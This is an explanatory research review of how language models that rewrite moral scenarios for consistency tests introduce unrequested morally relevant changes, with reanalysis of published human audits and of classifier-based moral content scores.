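# Unintended morally relevant changes when language models rewrite moral scenarios

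## What a rewritten moral case is supposed to hold fixed

Many people now ask large language models for advice about quarrels, duties and blame, and researchers study whether the models' judgments are consistent. A common method is to show a model two versions of a short story and compare its verdicts. The versions should differ in only one respect, so that a difference between the verdicts has only one possible explanation.

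Another language model often writes the altered version, and it sometimes changes more than the researcher asked for. It may leave out the fact that someone gave permission, or describe a person as careless who wasn't careless in the original. The two stories are then different moral cases, so a model that judges them differently may not have made a mistake.

A variant is an altered version of a moral case. The writer model produces the variant, and the judge model is the one whose moral verdicts the researchers are testing. Two versions form a minimal pair if they differ in one feature and in nothing else that matters. The target feature is the one the rewrite should change. Drift is an unrequested change in any other morally relevant feature.

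### Why researchers use pairs, and why models write them

Moral questions seldom come with an answer key, so a model's output usually cannot be checked against the right answers. Human responses can serve as a substitute, but Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that they are slow and expensive to collect, and cite estimates that 30% to 90% of responses from online recruitment platforms may be compromised. Using a second language model as the examiner does not help much, because one would first have to know that it has the ability being tested. Comparing a model's answers with each other avoids both problems.

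The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that the tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks how the outputs relate. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 4,713 can still check that the program gives the same result for −4,713. One such relation can be used to test millions of inputs without labelled answers.

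*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem": a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Comparing a model's verdicts on a pair of cases that differ in one feature is a way to find out whether that feature affected the verdict, which a single verdict cannot show.

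Simple substitution is enough to make a second version of a short sentence, but moral stories are harder to change. If a neighbour becomes a stranger, later sentences may need repair, and a human editor would need some minutes for each story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, started from 2,939 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They wanted eleven variants of each post, more than 32,000 texts in total, and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write them partly because it was cheap. Two reviewers then read 100 of the results. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write up to three variants per dilemma, reviewed the output by hand and kept 585 variants of 302 dilemmas.

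### Invariance tests and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gave the two main designs their present names and introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not change the right answer and expects the same output. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not affect whether a program classes the tweet as positive or negative. In a directional test, the change should move the answer a certain way. If the tester adds "You are lame" to the tweet, the program should not rate it as more positive.

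Invariance tests on moral cases follow the same pattern. If J(x) is the judge model's verdict on case x and w(x) is the variant, the test requires J(w(x)) = J(x). The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran such tests by altering the weather or the time of day in a post. Some flips would occur without any edit, because a judge model can give different verdicts on the same text. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor, which in their study ranged from about 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek V3. Kilov and colleagues instead asked models to list the morally relevant features of a case and measured whether the lists kept the same meaning after the edit.

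Sauter and Schirmer ran a directional test. Each of their dilemmas offers two actions, one of which, a\*, breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". They estimated the probability that a model picks a\* from sixty answers per dilemma, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options, and then computed

shift = p(a\* | variant) − p(a\* | original).

In one dilemma, a gang holds a group of hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. In the variant, the hostages are "your family". Psychological research on partiality predicts that this change makes the killing seem more acceptable, since people tolerate more rule-breaking on behalf of those close to them.

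An invariance test assumes that no morally relevant feature differs between the original case and the rewritten one. A directional test assumes that the target feature changed as intended and that nothing else bearing on the verdict changed. Kilov and colleagues note that unless their edits preserve the morally relevant structure of the case, a shift in the response could reflect a real change in the case. They add that an edit must be strong enough to distract a model, or a stable response would prove little. These two requirements are in tension, because a more distracting edit is also more likely to change the morally relevant structure.

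When the assumption fails in an invariance test, the result is a false inconsistency, where the judge model is marked wrong for giving different verdicts on two cases that differ morally. In a directional test, an unintended change can inflate or hide the measured effect of the target feature. The problem is also familiar outside ethics. Terragni reports that his group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, with tasks such as question answering, and inspected 937 apparent failures by hand, of which around 62% were real. He attributes some false alarms to transformations that accidentally changed the meaning, and others to how the outputs were compared.

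Whether an edit belongs in an invariance test or a directional one is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks emergencies create equal duties to everybody will expect the same verdict for a neighbour and a stranger, but someone who thinks closeness strengthens a duty will expect different verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva faced a similar difficulty when they added lines such as "I feel like I messed up here" to a post. They concede that a changed verdict might then be a reasonable response to new evidence or an effect of the rhetoric.

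### Features that can drift

An invented case will serve for illustration:

> Dan's flatmate lets him use her car in emergencies. One evening a neighbour knocks at the door, bleeding heavily from a cut arm. Dan drives the neighbour to hospital in the flatmate's car and scratches it while parking. Did Dan do anything wrong?

Much of the verdict depends on Dan's state of mind. His intention determines what he was doing, so he would deserve a different judgment if he had been waiting for an excuse to drive the car or had scratched it out of spite. Sauter and Schirmer, summarising research in moral psychology, note that people consistently judge intentional harms more harshly than accidents. Dan's knowledge matters too, because people are normally to blame only for what they knew or should have known. If he had known that an ambulance was already outside, he would have had much less reason to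 take the car.

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable. Dan is borrowing the car on agreed terms if the flatmate has given permission, but otherwise he is taking someone else's property, and only the emergency could excuse him.

The outcome affects how much harm there is to justify or repair, and its likelihood affects how much risk it was reasonable to take. Changing "will bleed to death" to "may need stitches" removes most of Dan's reason for acting. His causal role also matters, because people are mainly responsible for what they themselves cause. If another driver scraped the car in the hospital car park, Dan's only part in the damage was leaving it there.

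The relationship between the people in a case can change the verdict because roles carry duties, and parents owe their children things they do not owe others. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger but might for their own child.

Whether a rewrite must keep Dan's remorse fixed depends on the question. Regret afterwards cannot make taking the car permissible, so it should not affect a verdict on the act. It does bear on Dan's character and on whether he still owes an apology. Readers may take a question as loose as "Is Dan at fault?" to be about either the act or Dan himself.

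Evaluative words often convey facts as well as tone. "Careless," for example, implies that Dan took less care than he should have. A vivid description of suffering can also convey how serious the suffering is. According to research that Sauter and Schirmer cite, vivid detail about the harm an action directly causes makes people follow rules more strictly, while vivid detail about victims whose suffering the action would relieve makes people more willing to break a rule.

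Plausibility matters because a reader has to believe the story to judge it as written. If Dan lives across the road from the hospital, the reader may wonder why he needed a car and end up judging a case in which he had another motive.

### A fluent variant with three drifts

Suppose that a researcher now tells a writer model to make the injured person a stranger and to leave everything else as it is. The reply, also invented, might read:

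> One evening a stranger knocks at Dan's door, bleeding heavily from a cut arm. Dan drives the stranger to hospital in his flatmate's car and carelessly dents it while parking. Did Dan do anything wrong?

This version is slightly tighter than the original, and anyone who read it alone would think it was a good moral case. Readers would notice the changes only by comparing the two versions.

| Original | Variant | Feature | Status |
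|---|---|---|---|
| a neighbour | a stranger | relationship | target feature |
| the flatmate lets Dan use the car in emergencies | no mention of permission | consent | drift |
| scratches the car | dents the car | outcome | drift |
| no comment on how Dan parked | "carelessly" | tone, and with it the care Dan took | drift |

Suppose the judge model clears Dan in the original and finds him partly at fault in the variant. A thoughtful person could reach both verdicts without contradiction, because the variant adds three grounds for blaming Dan. A researcher running an invariance test would still record an inconsistency, and might attribute it to the model giving less weight to strangers rather than to these changes. The dropped permission is probably the weightiest of the three grounds and the easiest to overlook, since a reader checking the variant has to notice that a sentence is missing.

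Drift can also hide a real bias. If the writer model had kept the permission but made the wound life-threatening, the added urgency might have offset any bias the judge model had against strangers. The verdicts would then have matched, and the judge model would have passed the test despite its bias.

### Slips and vague instructions

In the car example, the writer model is at fault, since it had clear instructions and did not follow them. Such errors are easy to make because a writer model typically generates the whole story again instead of editing a single word in place, so it has to accurately reproduce every sentence that should stay the same.

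Drift can also occur because the researcher hasn't said what should stay fixed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's published instructions vary on this within one study. When they asked the writer model to change one trivial detail, they told it not to alter relationships, intentions, outcomes or anything else that could affect moral judgment. But for retelling a post in the third person, they only required it to preserve activities, settings and relationships, so it could have softened an intention without breaking an explicit rule. They also asked for "clear and neutral language", which is close to asking for a change of tone.

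When an instruction uses words such as "irrelevant" or "non-essential", the writer model has to decide what is morally relevant. In another condition, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked the model to remove one non-essential background sentence. In a post about body image, it removed the sentence that gave the narrator's age, height and weight. It is debatable whether this counts as drift, and human readers disagree about such cases. An instruction can also contradict itself. The third-person prompt forbade changes to relationships but suggested "their partner" as a way to refer to someone, and in one published example the model changed "my ex" to "their partner".

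### Implied change and information equivalence

An edit that changes only the intended detail can still cause implied change, in which readers infer something new about the case although no sentence states it. Suppose "neighbour" becomes "stranger" throughout the original story about Dan and nothing else changes. A neighbour has an obvious reason to knock at Dan's door, but with a stranger, readers may start to wonder whether there has been a fight in the street, or whether Dan is taking a risk by letting this person into the car. The flatmate's permission also looks different, because she may have had people like the neighbour in mind when she gave it. It is less clear that she would want an unknown person bleeding on the seats.

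Survey researchers met the same problem with human respondents. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, examined studies in which people read one of two versions of a scenario. Such a study can isolate the effect of the altered attribute only if the versions are information equivalent, meaning that they lead readers to the same beliefs about the background of the scenario. In symbols, let Z be 0 or 1 according to the version that reader i receives, and let B be that reader's beliefs about the background. The condition is

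B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every reader i.

Dafoe and colleagues expected this to fail often, because readers who learn one fact about a country will sensibly revise their beliefs about whatever tends to go with it. To test this, they gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier on ten background matters, such as its wealth, religion and alliances. In the plainest version of the story, the two groups differed on all ten. Those told the country was a democracy were more likely to picture it as rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any difference between the groups in support for an attack could therefore have come from these beliefs as well as from democracy itself.

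Questions like these, called placebo tests, would also suit moral pairs. A researcher could ask readers of both versions whether the flatmate would mind, or whether the injured person could have found other help. Not every difference in the answers would be a defect. Dan knows little about a stranger's character because that is part of what being a stranger means, but a fight in the street is not part of it. The researcher has to decide which beliefs belong to the target feature and which to the background.

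Dafoe and colleagues also compared ways to prevent the problem. Asking readers to treat the scenario as abstract had little effect. Stating background details reduced the problem for those details and closely related ones, but not for others. It can also make the problem worse. For example, telling readers that the country is in the Middle East would strengthen the link they draw between its form of government and its religion. Long lists of details also tend to produce implausible combinations.

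Letting chance decide the attribute inside the story worked best. In their version, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survives and the country remains a democracy, or the president dies and the army takes over. In Dan's case, a cyclist could crash outside the building and turn out to be either a neighbour or someone Dan has never met. The stranger's presence then needs no explanation, although the doubt about the flatmate's permission remains. The question also becomes narrower, because the result now concerns cyclists who crash outside the door.

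There is evidence that judge models draw the same kind of inferences as human readers. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, and varied only the price. When they had the model fill in details that the prompt left open, a higher price led it to give a higher price for the last purchase and for the competing product. As the price rose, the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell, while those of about 1,000 human respondents fell steadily. Shopping is very different from moral judgment, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism probably does, because a model that has learned which facts usually occur together will apply that knowledge to moral scenarios as readily as to groceries.

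Adding detail only partly solved the problem here too. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of the competing product in a Coca-Cola example, the simulated customers bought the cola if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise refused, as if only price mattered. In a moral case, a sentence explaining that the flatmate's permission covers strangers might likewise make permission the main consideration. Gui and Toubia preferred to tell the model that the price had been drawn at random, which improved predictions in every model they tried. This is harder to do in a test of moral consistency, because telling a judge model that the researcher has swapped a neighbour for a stranger also reveals what is being tested, and the model could give matching verdicts for that reason alone.

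## Human audits of moral cases rewritten by language models

The most direct way to measure drift is to have people compare rewritten cases with the originals and count the unrequested changes. Few such counts have been published for moral cases. The most detailed comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who had two reviewers check 100 of their rewritten Reddit posts. They report in the main text that 94% passed all checks, but the reviewers' answers to the individual questions, given in an appendix, are much less reassuring.

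### Eleven rewrites of every post

The posts come from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum whose members vote on who behaved badly in a conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took posts from January to March 2025, a period outside many models' known training data, and excluded any shorter than 1,000 characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each of the remaining 2,939 posts in eleven ways.

Three of the rewrites are surface edits, in which Gemini removes a background sentence, changes a trivial detail or adds an irrelevant sentence. Two others change the point of view. One retells the post in the first person without the forum's jargon and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the other retells it in the third person. All five serve as invariance tests.

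Each of the other six rewrites adds a persuasive sentence. Three push blame towards the narrator by having them express guilt, report that friends disapprove or admit to having acted this way before. The other three push blame towards the other person by having the narrator deny any wrongdoing, report that friends approve or complain that the other person always behaves like this. All six instructions also require Gemini to remove or replace any statement in the post that points the other way. A rewrite meant to make the narrator sound confident can therefore lose a line such as "I probably overreacted".

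Four models judged the results: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded Gemini because models may favour text they have written. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. The models judged each original three times, and the most frequent verdict served as the reference. They judged each variant once, and a verdict that differed from the reference counted as a flip.

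| Judge model | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips lie largely within the models' own inconsistency. Their noise floor is too high for this comparison, because it counts a post whenever the three readings of the original were not unanimous, whereas a flip compares one reading with a majority verdict. If a model gives its usual verdict on a post nine times out of ten, three readings will split 27% of the time, but a further reading will depart from the majority only about 12% of the time. The comparable noise would be roughly one to two thirds of the published figure,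 or about 3% to 5.5%, depending on how evenly the models' verdicts on a post are divided. Some of the surface flips therefore need another explanation, and GPT-4.1's flip rate exceeds even the uncorrected noise floor. The models may react to trivial details, or the edits may have changed something more substantial.

The flip rates for the point-of-view rewrites clearly exceed the noise, at 27.3% for the third-person retelling and 21.3% for the first-person one. However, the question also changed. Judges used the forum's labels to decide whether the narrator of an original post was "the asshole", but chose between labels about fault for the retold posts. Someone can be at fault without being "the asshole", so a judge could give different answers about the same events and still be consistent.

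Changing only how a judge has to answer can flip a similar share of verdicts. On unedited posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the judges had to explain themselves first, and 22.5% changed when the instructions moved to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions. The 24.3% figure therefore combines the effects of the new narration, the new labels and any drift, which the design cannot separate.

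### What the two reviewers found

The reviewers answered five yes-or-no questions about each of the 100 rewrites: whether it preserved the core moral conflict, whether the target feature had changed, whether there were unintended changes, whether the text was coherent and whether it passed overall. They agreed that every rewrite preserved the core moral conflict.

Reviewer 1 found unintended changes in 19 texts and Reviewer 2 in 8. They gave the same answer for 75 texts. These numbers are enough to work out how far their findings overlapped. If both reviewers flagged x texts, Reviewer 1 alone flagged 19 − x and Reviewer 2 alone flagged 8 − x. Those are the 25 texts on which they disagreed, so

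(19 − x) + (8 − x) = 25,

which gives x = 1.

| | Reviewer 2 flagged it | Reviewer 2 did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 flagged it | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| Reviewer 1 did not | 7 | 74 | 81 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

At least one reviewer saw an unintended change in 26 of the 100 texts, but they saw one in the same text only once.

Agreement on 75% of the texts may sound respectable, but two people who seldom flag anything will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

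κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the reviewers had flagged 19 and 8 texts at random, they would both have flagged about 1.5% of the texts (0.19 × 0.08) and both left about 74.5% unflagged (0.81 × 0.92). Chance agreement is therefore 76%. This is slightly higher than the reviewers' actual agreement, so kappa is −0.04, and one reviewer's flags did not help predict the other's.

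Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low kappas in their audit to a known weakness of the statistic. When almost all answers are the same, kappa can be close to zero even though the raters agree on nearly everything. This explains the result for the target feature, where Reviewer 1 answered yes for all 100 texts, so kappa had to be zero whatever Reviewer 2 answered. The explanation is less convincing for unintended changes. With the same totals, kappa would have been 0.54 if the texts Reviewer 1 flagged had included all eight that Reviewer 2 flagged. Complaints about coherence were even rarer, yet kappa was 0.32 because the one text Reviewer 1 objected to was among the five Reviewer 2 objected to.

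### How 94% could pass

The 94% comes from the question about whether a text passed overall. Reviewer 1 passed 99 texts and Reviewer 2 passed 95. They disagreed on six, so they never failed the same text, and both passed 94.

The 94 texts that passed were not all free of unintended changes. Reviewer 1 flagged 19 texts and failed only one, so at least 18 of the flagged texts passed. Only 74 texts went unflagged by both reviewers, so at least 20 of the 94 had a flag from at least one reviewer. The reviewers probably took the overall question to be whether a text was good enough to use. Reviewer 1 noticed more changes than Reviewer 2 but was also more willing to accept them.

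An invariance test needs a stricter standard than that, though it would be sensible for many other purposes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, and mention shifts in tone, awkwardly placed sentences and details that did not fit the context. An awkwardly placed sentence is probably harmless, but a shift in tone may matter, as it did with the word "carelessly" in the story about Dan.

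The flags therefore count unintended changes of every kind, including drift. The reviewers may also have missed some drift, especially where a fact had disappeared from a long post. The audit doesn't establish 26% as an upper limit on drift, or the single text that both reviewers flagged as a lower limit.

### What 100 texts cannot show

If the texts the reviewers checked were typical of all 32,329 rewrites, both reviewers would notice an unintended change in about 320 rewrites, and at least one reviewer would notice one in about 8,400. Changes in 320 rewrites would hardly affect the study's results, but changes in 8,400 might affect them a great deal.

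The sample is also too small to compare the eleven kinds of rewrite. If the texts were spread evenly, the reviewers saw about nine of each kind. Even if they had found no errors in nine third-person retellings, the true error rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of around 15% to within five percentage points would require about 200 texts of each kind, or 2,200 in total.

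A single average error rate is not very informative because the tasks are so different. A model that adds a sentence about the weather only has to copy the rest of the post, but one that retells the post in the third person has to change nearly every sentence. A separate error rate would be most useful for the two point-of-view rewrites, which make up 18% of the variants but produce more than a third of the flips.

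An audit's results also depend on which posts the reviewers read. The judge models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, and only 8.9% of those verdicts flipped. When they blamed no one, 54.0% of verdicts flipped. A small drift is more likely to change the verdict in these borderline cases, but a random sample would consist mostly of clearer ones. An audit could include more borderline posts and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

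The audit covers only one writer model, an inexpensive one from 2025. Stronger models may make fewer copying errors, though they would still have to follow the same instructions.

### Drift in the published examples

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print an example of each kind of rewrite. Three or four of the judge models changed their verdicts in every example, so the examples do not show how common drift is. A changed verdict does not by itself prove drift, because some of the edits look harmless. In one case, Gemini added only that the weather was unusually warm for the season, and most of the judges still changed their verdicts.

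The third-person example, in which an ex becomes a partner, looks much more serious. The original narrator dated someone for about seven months and writes that "he gave me his old gaming chair cuz I needed one" and that "after we broke up he said keep the chair". In Gemini's version, "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" and later told them to keep it. This leaves out the break-up, the reason for the gift and the fact that the chair had belonged to the ex. The paper may have shortened the quotation without marking the cut, although it marks omissions elsewhere with dots.

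These details could change who has the better claim to the chair. Someone who says "keep it" after a break-up, when people usually sort out their belongings, is giving up a claim to it. The same words from a current partner may only mean that the chair can stay for now. Gemini had instructions to leave relationships unchanged, so turning an ex into a partner is drift even if the quotation is incomplete.

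The example of a narrator denying any wrongdoing is harder to classify. Gemini removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up" and added one in which the narrator claims to have been justified. The researchers had asked for the new claim and for the removal of anything that contradicted it, so Gemini roughly followed its instructions. However, the deleted sentence expresses remorse and also reports that the narrator blew up. Unless the outburst appears elsewhere in the post, Gemini also removed an event, which the instructions did not allow.

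When narrators defended themselves, the judges blamed them 1.9 percentage points more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models find open self-defence less credible. But in some of these cases the rewrite had also removed the narrator's expressions of regret, and the judges may have reacted to that instead. Testing one version that only adds the denial and another that only removes the regret would separate the two explanations.

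A similar doubt affects the example that van Nuenen and Sachdeva discuss at most length. The narrator's girlfriend often gets anxious after having caffeine, and the narrator tries to talk her out of a cup of Earl Grey. The original ends by asking whether that was wrong. Gemini replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four judges went from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the two versions factually identical. The events are the same, but a narrator who wonders whether they went too far has a different attitude from one who is sure of being right. It is reasonable to consider that difference on a forum that judges people as well as acts.

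In the example about a mother-in-law's car expenses, Gemini was instructed to present her behaviour as part of a pattern. It used one of the two suggested phrases, "This is just how they always act", almost word for word, but added "expecting others to foot the bill for her luxuries". The instructions didn't ask it to claim that she feels entitled to other people's money or that the car is a luxury. In another example, Gemini was instructed to have a woman who had rejected her husband's choice of gift admit that she had reacted this way before. It added that she does so when her expectations "aren't perfectly met", which also makes her sound spoilt.

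Gemini's removal of the narrator's age, height and weight from the body-image post is easier to defend, since it had to cut something descriptive. But the figures correspond to a body-mass index of about 34, which doctors class as obese. This could affect whether a comment about the narrator's body seems worried or merely cruel. Without the figures, readers have to guess the narrator's size, and their guesses will differ.

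Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge part of the problem in their study's limitations. They write that even point-of-view rewrites can subtly change "implicated agency, intent salience, or social distance", which can matter morally. This means a retelling can affect who seems responsible, how clearly readers see people's intentions and how close the people seem to be. The gaming-chair example shows at least the last two, since the rewrite omits the reason for the gift and makes the ex a partner.

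The concession does not fit well with the abstract, which calls the point-of-view shifts "content-preserving" and treats the flips as instability. After these rewrites, the judges less often blamed one party and more often blamed everyone or no one. Gemini's neutral language could have caused this by making both sides sound more reasonable. The judges may also be more even-handed when nobody is telling the story from their own side. Checking more of the retellings for softened descriptions would help decide between these explanations.

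### Other human checks

For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, two experts checked the details that a model had added to 30 vignettes and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant to the moral dilemmas. This measures moral relevance more directly than a count of all unintended changes does. But the experts were checking additions, so they would not necessarily have noticed a missing fact. And even if they had found no failures in the 30 vignettes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%.

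Sauter and Schirmer reviewed GPT-4o's variants for naturalness and feasibility. A variant can be natural and feasible and still contain new facts, as their published hostage dilemma shows. In one variant, the hostages' screams are heard on a recording that the original never mentions. Another was supposed to make the benefits of killing the gang's leader explicit, but GPT-4o added a new benefit, that the killing could prevent further crimes by the gang. It had instructions to keep the core outcomes fixed.

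In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote vignettes, partly to remove morally loaded language, and an independent expert in moral philosophy selected the best twelve. This is a sensible way to get good test cases, but it doesn't show how often the rewriting went wrong, because the expert may have passed over acceptable vignettes as well as faulty ones. Asking the model to remove loaded language is also risky, because deleting a loaded word can delete the fact it conveys.

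A study from outside ethics suggests that reviewers would disagree even about much simpler texts. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language technology researchers compared scientific claims side by side with versions rewritten by a model. The changed words were highlighted, and the researchers judged whether the meaning was the same. They found it preserved in 81.8% of 391 judgments, but one researcher saw a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They did not all judge the same claims, so part of the gap may come from the material. The paper presents the range as evidence that the task itself is difficult.

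Kappa was low in this study too, and the paper gives the same reason, that most of the answers were identical. It therefore also uses AC1, a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to such imbalance. For van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers, AC1 would be about 0.67, compared with a kappa of −0.04. The AC1 value comes mostly from the 74 texts in which neither reviewer saw a problem, and there was still only one text in which both did.

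Highlighting the changed words would also help reviewers of moral cases notice deleted sentences. They would still have to decide whether a change matters, and a yes-or-no question about unintended changes leaves each reviewer to choose a threshold.

### Checking every pair before the experiment

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave their annotators more specific questions and checked every pair of phrases before using it. They wanted to know whether 14 language models use the same internal components for moral judgments as for judgments about manners, prudence, taste or evidence, so they needed pairs that differed in only one kind of standard. In a moral pair, for example, someone comforts or mocks a crying child, while in an etiquette pair a guest greets or avoids the host of a party.

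The researchers say they wrote the pairs themselves, so the results show how often carefully constructed pairs fail when other people read them, not drift by a writer model. The two versions in each pair differed by only one to three tokens (words or parts of words).

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing what kind each was meant to be. They chose the better version, said whether the phrases expressed a judgment of anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how far each of the five standards was at stake. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators chose the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. Moral pairs also needed a median moral rating of at least 2, and all other pairs needed a median of at most 1. Liga and colleagues set these rules before collecting ratings.

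| Intended kind of pair | Rated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 89 | 80 |
| Other standard of conduct or quality | 113 | 107 |
| Descriptive, with nobody's conduct judged | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 242 | 227 |

All 15 rejected pairs failed because too few annotators identified the intended kind of standard, usually because another kind seemed just as relevant. None failed because annotators preferred the wrong version, so all 15 would have passed if annotators had only judged which version was better. About one in ten of the moral pairs failed, even though the edits were tiny and the researchers had designed the pairs for this contrast.

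Liga and colleagues' annotators agreed well on most questions. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.98 for which version was better and 0.88 for the moral rating, but only 0.34 for how much worse the worse version was. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reviewers had an alpha of −0.07 on the question about unintended changes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because short phrases are much easier to compare than long Reddit posts. But Liga and colleagues' annotators also had a definition of each standard and rated each one separately, which probably helped.

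Separate ratings can also reveal an unintended meaning in a pair that passes. Many of the prudential pairs, those about a person's own interests, had the form "choosing X based on Y", and annotators often took these to be partly about good use of evidence. The prudential pairs that stayed in the study had an average rating of 2.1 for prudence and 0.9 for evidence. Only 15 of these 37 pairs met the stricter rule for confirming that prudence was the main issue, and Liga and colleagues had to get 17 more pairs rated to reach that number.

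Their earlier experiments show why such checks are useful. An initial search found internal features that responded to moral prompts but hardly at all to neutral ones. However, the moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". When the researchers swapped the endings in one model, the features responded strongly to neutral content followed by "morally" and almost stopped responding to moral content followed by "typically", which showed that they had mostly been detecting the word "morally". Someone checking only the phrases' moral content would have had no reason to object to the endings.

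Liga and colleagues used three language models instead of human annotators to check 35 additional comparisons, after the models passed a test against the human ratings. Each comparison kept the situation the same and changed who would bear the consequences, for example by replacing "your child's seatbelt" with "your own seatbelt". The first version was meant to raise a moral question and the second usually a prudential one. Both versions passed the check in only 23 of the 35 comparisons.

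## Automated comparison of moral content before and after rewriting

A program can compare hundreds of thousands of texts with their originals, far more than the few hundred that human reviewers can. Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, had 12 language models edit 20,980 texts and used a classifier to score the moral content before and after. When the request didn't mention morality, revising and rewriting hardly changed the overall level of moral content. However, the scores leave out most of the features that decide a moral case.

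### Five scores for each text

The classifier follows Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five foundations, each pairing a virtue with a vice. Care/harm covers protecting people and hurting them, fairness/cheating covers justice and deceit, and loyalty/betrayal covers standing by one's group or deserting it. Authority/subversion covers respect for rules and traditions, and purity/degradation covers what people hold sacred. For example, a tweet urging help for flood victims should score high on care/harm.

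The texts came from five collections of tweets, Reddit posts and news in which human annotators had marked moral foundations. The classifier, ME2-BERT, gives each foundation a score from 0 to 1, and Greco and colleagues counted a foundation as present if it scored above 0.5. They kept only texts on which the classifier agreed with the annotators about all five foundations, which left 10,490 of the 80,700 texts with a moral label. They added the same number of texts in which neither the annotators nor the classifier found moral content.

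The writer models were small, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, and anyone could download them at the end of 2024. Four were "abliterated", meaning altered so that they would no longer refuse requests. The plain request was "Please, revise the following text" (or "rewrite" or "continue"), with an instruction to return only the result. Unlike some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompts, it did not list anything that had to stay unchanged.

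### Vertical and horizontal shift

Greco and colleagues measured two kinds of change. The vertical shift shows whether the moral content became stronger or weaker overall. To calculate it, they first transform each score x:

φ(x) = x + 0.5 × σ(10(x − 0.5)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ rises most steeply in the middle, so φ gives extra weight to changes near 0.5, where a foundation switches from absent to present. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as 0.22, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.15 counts as only 0.11. The vertical shift is the average change in the transformed scores:

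V = (1/5) × Σ [φ(score after) − φ(score before)], summed over the five foundations.

The horizontal shift shows whether the foundations changed places. Five foundations form ten pairs, and

H = (number of pairs whose order reverses) / 10.

A text can have a large horizontal shift and no vertical shift at all, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Foundation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | 0.8 | 0.6 |
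| Fairness/cheating | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Authority/subversion | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Purity/degradation | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The same five values appear in both columns, so V = 0. But fairness now ranks above care and authority now ranks above loyalty, so two of the ten pairs have reversed and H = 0.2. An edit might do this by shifting a story's emphasis from someone's injury to the lie that led to it.

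### What the models changed

Greco and colleagues also tried asking the models to emphasise any moral dimension they detected. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the 12 models for each task.

| Request | Task | Vertical shift | Horizontal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Plain | Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Plain | Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
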